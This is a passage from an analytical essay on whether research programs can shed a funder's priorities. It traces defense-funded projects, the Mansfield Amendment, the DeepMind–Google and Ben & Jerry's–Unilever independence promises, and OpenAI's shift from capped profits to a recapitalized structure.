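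By June 2026 Boston Dynamics was openly seeking government business, including defense. Its chief legal officer told a House subcommittee that U.S. and allied militaries already used its robots to deal with improvised bombs and guard valuable sites (Fiorillo, 2026, *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*). He called advanced mobile robots "dual-use", predicted that agile ones would eventually be useful on the battlefield, and said federal agencies should become early buyers in areas including defense. The company says the Dutch defense ministry has ordered 19 Spots for its bomb disposal teams. None of this breaks the pledge, since a bomb disposal robot is not a weapon. But the company still loses money and has warned Congress that subsidized Chinese rivals may drive American producers out of the market, so it has good reason to want the Pentagon as a customer.

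### The Mansfield Amendment

The three programs changed sponsors gradually and with little open conflict. In 1969 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, sought a law to shift military money out of general science. He thought civilian agencies such as NSF should pay for basic research and that universities relied too heavily on the Pentagon.

His amendment became Section 203 of the military authorization act of November 1969. The act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred spending the money it authorized on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This ruled out mathematics that might help with code-breaking in twenty years, because the relationship was not "apparent", and mathematics that was useful to the armed forces only in general, because it served no "specific" function.

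The strict wording lasted less than a year. In October 1970 Congress replaced it, requiring only that research have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship" to a military function. Almost any research has a potential military use, and the Secretary, who would judge whether it qualified, wanted to fund it.

In 1972 ARPA transferred a dozen university materials research laboratories to NSF, partly because of the amendment. Many other projects kept their defense funding with new paperwork. A 1971 study by Stanford students and faculty, subtitled *Two Perceptions: The Investigator's and the Sponsor's*, compared researchers' descriptions of their defense-funded projects with the Pentagon's descriptions of the same projects. A professor could describe a project as basic science while a Washington official justified it as a contribution to a weapon. Such paired descriptions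 lend some support to Forman's side of his argument with Kevles, but they can't settle it.

AI researchers have often blamed the amendment for ARPA's move away from open-ended work in the 1970s, but the dates fit only loosely. ARPA began a five-year program on speech understanding in 1971, after the amendment was softened, and kept expanding ARPANET throughout. The greatest pressure on AI research came around 1975, when a new director, George Heilmeier, asked for results that the military could use soon. The amendment may have made this easier by getting officials used to writing a military justification for every project. But Heilmeier had his own reasons, including disappointment with AI's results, and it isn't possible to separate his influence from Mansfield's using the budget record alone.

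The law made military priorities more binding on researchers who wanted to keep their Pentagon money, because it allowed the Pentagon to fund research only for military reasons. A scientist could escape those priorities only if NSF had enough money to take over the project, and Congress gave NSF far too little to replace everything the Pentagon was paying for.

### MIT and Stanford give up their laboratories

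Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT designed the system that guided Apollo astronauts to the Moon. It also designed guidance for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, and in 1969 it was working on Poseidon, which could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Many arms control experts thought such missiles would speed up the arms race.

Protesters asked MIT to stop the weapons work. Most did not ask it to get rid of the laboratory, and some opposed that. That spring MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a review panel that included the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky argued for keeping the laboratory on campus, where people could see what it did and limit it. The panel recommended a better balance between military and civilian projects, with a standing committee to review new ones. In November demonstrators blocked the entrance to one of the laboratory's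 buildings until the police cleared them.

Johnson first tried to find civilian work on a large enough scale. NASA was already a major customer, but its spending on Apollo was falling, and nobody else offered comparable sums for precision guidance. In May 1970 he announced that MIT would separate from the laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit in 1973.

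Military work did not shrink as a result. Draper's engineers went on from Poseidon to its successor, Trident, and the laboratory still works on Trident guidance. MIT also kept the Defense Department-funded Lincoln Laboratory, which does a great deal of classified work at an Air Force base outside Boston.

A dispute over military research at Stanford also ended in separation. Stanford's trustees had founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research, and by the late 1960s much of its business came from the Defense Department, including work connected with the war in Southeast Asia. In April 1969, several hundred students spent nine days occupying the Applied Electronics Laboratory, a campus building used for classified research. They wanted the university to take closer control of SRI and stop its research on chemical and biological weapons and on counterinsurgency.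 The trustees instead decided in May to separate SRI from the university, and it became independent in 1970.

Stanford ended classified research on its own campus, which was part of what the students wanted. They had also asked for more control over SRI, but the trustees' decision left the university with none. SRI kept its defense customers. It ran the information center for ARPANET and then for the military networks that followed, and in the 2000s DARPA funded an SRI project on software assistants that led to Apple's Siri.

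### The four tests applied

Only some of these programs pass even two of the four tests for shedding a funder's priority.

| Case | Did the work change? | Who pays now? | Who can veto a return? | Did it survive a costly conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARPANET and its successors | Yes, though military networking continued separately | Mainly companies and their subscribers | No single body, but nobody owns the whole network either | No such conflict arose |
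| Tor | Yes, from cover for the Navy to anonymity for anyone | A mixture, with 35% from the U.S. government in 2023–24 | The nonprofit's board | Partly: it withstood attacks by one agency, but no funder is known to have issued an ultimatum |
| Boston Dynamics | Largely, though it still sells to militaries | Hyundai and commercial customers | Hyundai, which could also order a return | None known |
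| Research under the Mansfield Amendment | In some programs | NSF for some, the Pentagon for many | Congress | No: Congress weakened the rule within a year |
| Draper Laboratory | No | Still largely the military | Its own board, which has not wanted one | The missile work survived |
| SRI | Not much | Government, including defense, and companies | Its own board | The defense work survived |

The last two rows look better if the university counts as the program. Stanford stopped classified research on campus and gave up an institute that brought it money and contacts, so it passes the first test and arguably the fourth. MIT gave up one weapons laboratory but kept another large defense laboratory, so it passes only in part. A university that gives up a laboratory can reasonably say that it no longer takes part in the work, but the separations did nothing to address concerns about the missiles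 themselves.

### Consent or power

Non-defense funding and civilian demand for the same product help to explain why the first three programs moved and the Draper Laboratory did not. Funding alone was not enough, since Draper had a large civilian customer in NASA. Universities wanted a network for the same reasons ARPA did, dissidents and ordinary web users wanted the anonymity that the Navy wanted, and factories had a use for robots that could walk. Almost nobody outside the armed forces needs a device to steer submarine-launched warheads. Draper's staff could have moved to other problems, but they would have had to leave behind much of the expertise that made them valuable.

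Open standards mattered for ARPANET and Tor because anyone could build on the work without the funder's permission. Boston Dynamics moved away from defense funding without open standards, through its acquisition by another company.

In all three cases, the funder seems to have been content to let the program go. ARPA had been looking for someone to take over its network since the early 1970s, the Navy's plan for Tor needed outsiders, and the Marines did not want the mule. Where the military wanted to keep the work, as with missile guidance, it continued. The cases therefore show that a program can leave a funder that does not mind, but they are little evidence of what happens when the funder objects. None of the three programs is known to have refused a direct demand from the agency paying for it, and even if one had, six well-known cases would be too few to establish a rule.

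A funder's consent can become hard to take back. In 1980 the Defense Department could probably have kept ARPANET for defense contractors. By 1990 it could switch off its own machines, but thousands of networks were running TCP/IP, and the protocol's rules were public. Even an earlier attempt might not have held the technology back for long. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* acknowledges that the internet might have appeared without ARPA, because scientists in several countries were working on similar ideas. Tor's funders can't take back its code either, although they can stop paying its developers. Boston Dynamics has no equivalent protection, because its designs belong to one owner, who could withdraw the 2022 pledge at any time.

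Giving a technology away protects a program from its old funder, but it doesn't help the program keep a promise to restrict how people use the technology. Anyone could use TCP/IP, so nobody could have stopped DARPA from building battlefield networks with it. A developer that wants to keep its systems away from some users has to keep control of the systems, and whoever owns the developer can take over that control.

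## Independence promised by a corporate owner

Founders who sell a company give up control of it, so some ask the buyer for promises first. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, did this when they sold it to Google in 2014. Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, did the same when it agreed to join Unilever in 2000. Both sellers wanted a large company's resources without taking on all of its priorities. Unilever's promises are in a contract that is now public, while most of what the public knows about Google's comes from interviews and anonymous sources.

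### DeepMind's conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). Peter Thiel, later one of OpenAI's first backers, had invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised early on. He and the other early investors made a 5,000% return on the sale and no longer had a financial stake in whether Google kept its word.

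DeepMind's founders have said that they sold on two conditions: Google would not use their technology for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee it. The military condition may have been a clause in the sale contract, but nobody has published such a clause. Hodson reported that the companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Neither company has released the agreement or named the board's members.

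Even a signed agreement would have been awkward to enforce. DeepMind, whose founders now worked for Google, would have had to sue its own parent company. Outsiders could not have sued, because they had never seen the terms.

The military condition was eventually tested. In 2025, Google dropped a separate pledge, made in 2018, not to build AI for weapons. It later agreed to let the Defense Department use its models for almost any purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, tried to prevent the deal and resigned when he failed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a July 2026 commentary on the resignation, calls the outcome "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. No lawsuit over the condition is publicly known.

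### The bid for a separate company

DeepMind's leaders also spent years seeking a separate legal structure with its own board. They considered a form common among nonprofits, reasoning that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. According to the summary in Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis had told staff on a video call in April that the effort was over. He said an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

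The account of the call came from unnamed people. Google and DeepMind confirmed on the record that Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, sat on the board and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join it. No signed agreement to create a separate company has come to light, so DeepMind probably had nothing to enforce. Google was entitled to say no. DeepMind had been negotiating for independence after its sale to Google, when its main leverage was the threat that its people would leave.

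In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. Google announced the merger openly, and no outside body had the power to stop it. Hassabis ran the combined unit, Google DeepMind, but a later separation from Google would mean dividing staff, software and computers that served Google's own products.

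### Safety oversight inside Google DeepMind

In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which Ibrahim chaired with Helen King, a vice president, reviewed research and projects against Google's AI principles. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks. The unit had also published a safety framework that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. If a model reached a dangerous level of capability, staff were to prepare a response that the councils could review.

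Everyone who led these councils worked for Google. They may have had real influence, since they included a chief operating officer and a co-founder. But no public document gives either council a veto that Google's management could not override, or protects its members from removal.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and also that his main focus was the Gemini roadmap, Google's plan for its AI models.

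Employees who oppose a decision can still hurt the company by protesting or leaving. Axios reported widespread staff pushback and the loss of several top researchers, and some company sources partly blamed low morale for a months-long delay to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model. This is a form of enforcement, but a blunt one, because the researchers most worried about safety may be the first to leave.

### What Unilever signed

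Unilever agreed to pay $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, which had sales of $237 million in 1999. When they announced the deal, Ben & Jerry's and Unilever (2000) promised that an independent board would lead on the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Co-founder Ben Cohen later submitted the contract to a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). Section 6.14 of the contract divides power between an 11-member board and Conopco, the Unilever subsidiary that became Ben & Jerry's only shareholder.

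| Matter | Ben & Jerry's board | Conopco or Unilever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | Seven "Class I" directors choose the candidates for their own seats each year | Must elect those candidates, and may remove one only if most of the class ask in writing; picks one director of its own |
| Social mission | Has "primary responsibility" | Must not stop the company from meeting its obligations |
| Brand | A majority can block product changes, marketing or trademark licenses that it reasonably finds harmful to the brand's essential integrity | No stated power to overrule a reasonable finding |
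| Chief executive | Takes part in discussions | Appoints, pays and removes |
| Annual business plan | Takes part in good-faith talks | Decides if the talks fail |
| Charity | Allocates at least $1.1 million a year, adjusted for inflation and sales | After ten years, can end the payments if the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work is no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever |
| Finance and operations | None beyond the powers above | Has "primary responsibility" |

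These terms are much stronger than any known from the DeepMind sale. They specify who decides and what those people can block, and they restrict the owner's power to replace them. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The protections were weak where the owner kept control. The board could block the chief executive's marketing, but the chief executive's job depended on Conopco. After ten years, the promise to pay for charity held only as long as Unilever found the recipient acceptable.

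### The promises in court

The arrangement seems to have worked for about two decades. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont plant and resisting cheaper ingredients. This is a plaintiff's account, but Unilever had little reason to fight over decisions of that size.

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5-2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had already closed.

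The judge refused to block the sale, and the parties settled that December. Zinger kept the business. In return, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority. It also promised $5 million to groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million to a company supporting Palestinian farmers. The board failed to stop the sale, but the contract gave it enough leverage to make Unilever pay.

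In November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking the company's call for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the executive had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That month, new governance rules made several long-serving directors ineligible, and Mittal lost her position as chair. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of the rules. Because directors serve one-year terms, an owner that decides who is eligible may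 be able to change the board without removing anyone.

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. According to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026), he held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the Class I directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over appointing and removing directors. The directors can still challenge the eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over $4.5 million that they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement.

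Days later the company named three new directors and said it intended to replace the foundation entirely. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (both quoted in Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation had joined the lawsuit earlier in the year because, it said, Magnum had stopped funding it. In July Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December 1 the foundation planned to close by year's end, and Magnum was calling the foundation's account a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The remaining claims are still in court.

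### A promise to a company the buyer then owns

The *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) had three parties: Ben & Jerry's, Conopco, and a second company that Unilever used to carry out the merger. Once the sale closed, Unilever controlled all three, including the company to which it had promised independence. The old shareholders had taken their cash, which left the independent directors to enforce the promise. The court has now decided that for most purposes they can't sue in the company's name.

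This problem applies to almost any promise made at an acquisition, including Google's. A seller has the most bargaining power just before it signs, and afterwards the buyer usually controls the only party with a clear right to enforce the promise. A better contract could help by giving named directors or an outside charity the right to sue, making the owner pay their legal costs, and preventing the owner from changing who is eligible to serve. The buyer could also provide several years of funding upfront, so that it can't win a dispute by withholding money.

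Even so, the written terms seem to have helped the board. They gave it enough standing to negotiate a settlement worth $25 million on paper, and they put the dispute on the public record, whereas DeepMind's staff could only argue or resign. The terms made it slower and more expensive for the owner to get its way, but so far they have not stopped it.

The companies differed in other ways, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether a written contract protects independence better than an informal assurance. DeepMind may have had a signed agreement that nobody has published. Google also had much more to gain from controlling AI than Unilever had from controlling an ice cream brand's politics. Ben & Jerry's made an operating profit of $13.5 million in the year before its sale, while DeepMind needed its owner's money to keep operating.

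### The owner's side

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. A company spending that much of its shareholders' money has good reason to want a say in the work. An owner may also be sued over decisions it didn't make. After Ben & Jerry's withdrew from the West Bank, Zinger sued over the loss of a 34-year business relationship, and investors sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the board's decision.

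Independent directors can behave badly too. Magnum says Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. The 2000 agreement let the owner remove an independent director only if most of her colleagues asked. Directors who choose their own successors are well protected from the owner, but they are accountable to almost nobody else.

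Google's best argument is that DeepMind gained more than it lost. It got computing power that few organizations could have paid for in 2014, and it went on to build AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that helped Hassabis and John Jumper win a Nobel Prize in 2024. The merger with Brain then put Hassabis in charge of AI models that reach a huge number of people through Google's products. A small independent laboratory with excellent safety rules might have had no influence on the systems that mattered.

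This is plausible, but nobody knows what an independent DeepMind would have done. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enormous sums without selling themselves outright, though their investors also had demands. Executives can also lose the influence that comes with a job when they leave it, and Hassabis no longer runs the unit day to day.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest. Google will be an investor in the company and its cloud provider.

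## How investors changed OpenAI's structure

OpenAI raised money in stages, first from donors and then from investors who wanted a return, rather than selling itself outright as DeepMind did. Its nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company that now does OpenAI's work. But the nonprofit has given up its claim to the largest possible profits, and the duty to put the mission ahead of investors now covers only some of the company's decisions.

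### From donors to investors

OpenAI's early donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, according to OpenAI (2024). Microsoft and Google each added at least $50 million in cloud computing credits and discounts. None of these contributions bought a share of any profits. They were enough for a laboratory that published papers and experimented with robots and game-playing programs, but OpenAI's leaders came to believe that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donations could buy.

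OpenAI's founders discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted control of it, and the other founders refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman testified that they thought no single person should control AGI. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI still needed money. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the court, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

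### A limit on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and moved most of its staff there. Investors would receive profits up to a limit, and the nonprofit would get everything above it. The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, put in a little over $100 million, and their limit was 100 times what they invested.

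In an example from TechCrunch, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. Suppose this investor's share of the profits would have come to $3 billion without the cap. The investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If the share came to $400 million, a 40-fold return, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments ever made, which its founders thought AGI might make possible.

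Investors also accepted limits on their influence. They and the employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their own returns. According to OpenAI, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI said then that it would work only on new technology, not commercial products, but that lasted about a year. By 2020 it needed to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. The need for the next round of funding was enough to change what the staff worked on, even though the board's legal powers had not changed and no investor is known to have demanded a product.

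The profit limit could also change. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each later investor, and by 2021 Altman described it as "single digits", apparently for new investment, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's early capital, with $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could still refuse to license a technology if doing so went against its mission.

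In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. The memo became evidence in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reported that a footnote added a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. With that increase, the limit on Microsoft's return would do little to restrain an investor willing to wait.

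### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who voted for the removal, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had discussed those concerns with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and gathered screenshots at their request.

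The board had the legal power to remove Altman. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no board seat. But Altman was back within five days, because people who had no say in the decision could do severe harm to the company if the board stood by it.

By November 20, more than 500 of about 700 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a petition threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm invested in OpenAI was understood to have helped draft it. Many employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. It is impossible to say how many signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many to protect the sale.

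Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning of Altman's dismissal. He offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and Microsoft began preparing almost immediately to absorb much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Because Microsoft had huge computing resources and had offered to hire everyone, the staff's threat to resign was much more credible. Microsoft also had its own rights to OpenAI's technology, so it would not have had to start again.

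An independent board can more easily accept a loss that the program would survive, but OpenAI's board was likely to lose most of the laboratory. If it had held out, it might have kept control of an organization with few researchers while those who left continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. So even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided to give in.

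Altman also consulted Microsoft about who should supervise him after his return. In text messages from November 21, which the court released in full in 2026, he discussed possible directors with Nadella, Smith and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. When Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, came up, Scott's answer was a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo and asked the executives whether they could accept it. Those three became the board. Altman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in 2024.

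Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board did have that legal right, but it was negotiating with Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive, and he was checking its future members with OpenAI's largest investor. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem.

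The episode is weaker evidence about safety commitments than it appears. The directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty with them, and they did not publicly connect it to a dangerous model or a broken safety promise. They also explained little. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement, and the staff had no better basis for siding with the board. A board that halted one model's release and published its reasons might keep more of its employees. Still, no later board could assume that the legal power to remove the chief executive would be enough.

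### Money with a deadline

By the fall of 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion for the year, according to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University. In October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, enough to cover about 16 months of losses at that rate. Investors could ask for the money back if OpenAI had not completed its move to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

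Accounts of the exact terms differ. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that some investors could renegotiate or take back their funds. The Peak, citing documents seen by The New York Times, reports that the investment would turn into debt. Either way, missing the deadline could have left OpenAI owing money it had probably already spent.

That December OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some potential investors had reportedly declined to invest because of the structure and the profit cap (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI also complained that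 its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a feature it had presented as a protection in 2019.

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the clearest figure for how much funding depended on OpenAI changing its structure. On March 31, 2025, SoftBank agreed to an investment of up to $40 billion, part of which it planned to pass on to other investors. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI reorganized by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances, and only $10 billion if it did not. Missing the deadline would therefore cost OpenAI up to $20 billion, half of the total.

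SoftBank's published condition for the larger payment was a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the set of rules for who gets paid from a company's profits, in what order and how much. The announcement did not require the nonprofit to give up control, although the full contract may have included other conditions.

This distinction became important in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. But OpenAI (2025) also announced that it would replace the capped-profit arrangement with ordinary stock. The nonprofit kept its power to choose directors, and investors got the change in profit sharing that SoftBank had asked for.

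Altman argued that capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many companies were competing. This is only partly convincing, because if competition kept OpenAI's profits modest, the higher caps would never take effect and investors would lose little by leaving them in place. A better practical argument was that a company with a different cap for each investor is hard to value and would have trouble selling identical shares to the public.

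OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, because their 2019 partnership restricted how OpenAI could raise capital. The October 2025 deal lifted that restriction, according to Fortune. Microsoft received extended rights to OpenAI's technology and a stake worth about $135 billion, with no cap on its return. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

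### What the nonprofit gained and lost

Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI employees and outside advocates, compared the old structure with the first plan and the final structure in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The main differences are listed below.

| Matter | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
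| The nonprofit's control | Direct control of the company | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can halt a model's release |
| Authority over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special authority | No special authority beyond the powers above |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

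OpenAI argues that the nonprofit remained in control and became rich enough to act on its mission before AGI arrives. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would commit $25 billion to health research and to reducing risks from AI. Under the old arrangement, most of the nonprofit's financial claim would have been worthless unless profits exceeded the caps. SoftBank's payment shows that the deal also helped OpenAI raise money, as the company had said it would.

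That payment does not prove that every concession was necessary. New investors may have insisted on uncapped shares, but the earlier ones had already invested under a cap. The earlier investors probably won concessions because they had bargaining power. Microsoft could hold up the deal, and the 2024 investors had a claim to their money if it failed.

Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends mostly on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the caps let investors and staff receive a total of $300 billion, and the nonprofit got everything above that. Under the new structure, the nonprofit gets 26% of all profits. The results below leave out the old 2% stake and the right to extra shares.

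| OpenAI's total profits over time | Nonprofit's amount with caps | Nonprofit's amount with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off with shares than under the old profit caps unless total profits exceed about $405 billion. In 2019 OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If that forecast is right, the nonprofit gave up an enormous amount, but it may have done well if the market is as crowded as Altman later described. The reported 20% annual increase in the caps would also have reduced the value of the nonprofit's claim to profits above them. If the increase applied to every cap, five increases would raise the $300 billion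 limit to almost $750 billion, and the nonprofit would be better off under the caps only if total profits exceeded about $1 trillion.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Outsiders cannot check that figure or OpenAI's own valuation very well because OpenAI has not published the individual caps or the full terms for the extra shares. The $130 billion is also less of an improvement on earlier offers than it looks. In 2024 the reported plan was to give the nonprofit about $37.5 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, and most of the difference comes from the rise in OpenAI's valuation, which more than tripled between that fall's funding round and the recapitalization.

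The Foundation's control over the company is harder to value. At the time, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and one of those was due to leave the company's board within a year. Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote, the Foundation's 26% would not be enough to block them. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the right to extra shares would reward the Foundation for favoring speed over caution.

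Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to use that control, and it failed. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. His testimony supports the critics' view that the nonprofit could not supervise a large company, but it also means the old structure they wanted to preserve had been weaker in practice than on paper.

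Critics can name specific rights that the nonprofit has lost, but they cannot show that OpenAI could still have competed if the nonprofit had kept them, or that the old board would have used them. OpenAI did raise the money, and the Foundation has real legal powers. OpenAI has not yet shown that the Foundation would use those powers against the company's largest investors.

### Toward a public listing

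OpenAI's need for capital kept growing after the recapitalization. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would raise its stake to about 13%, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). In May a judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit to undo the restructuring, after a jury found he had filed it too late.

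OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. It had not decided when to go public and said that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company was still losing money, and Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, said OpenAI had few other sources of the capital it needed.

The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from a special class of stock, not from its 26% stake, so going public would not by itself end that right. But if OpenAI sold new shares, the Foundation's percentage would fall unless it acquired more shares, and a smaller stake would make it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director.

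## Legal duties to a mission and who can enforce them

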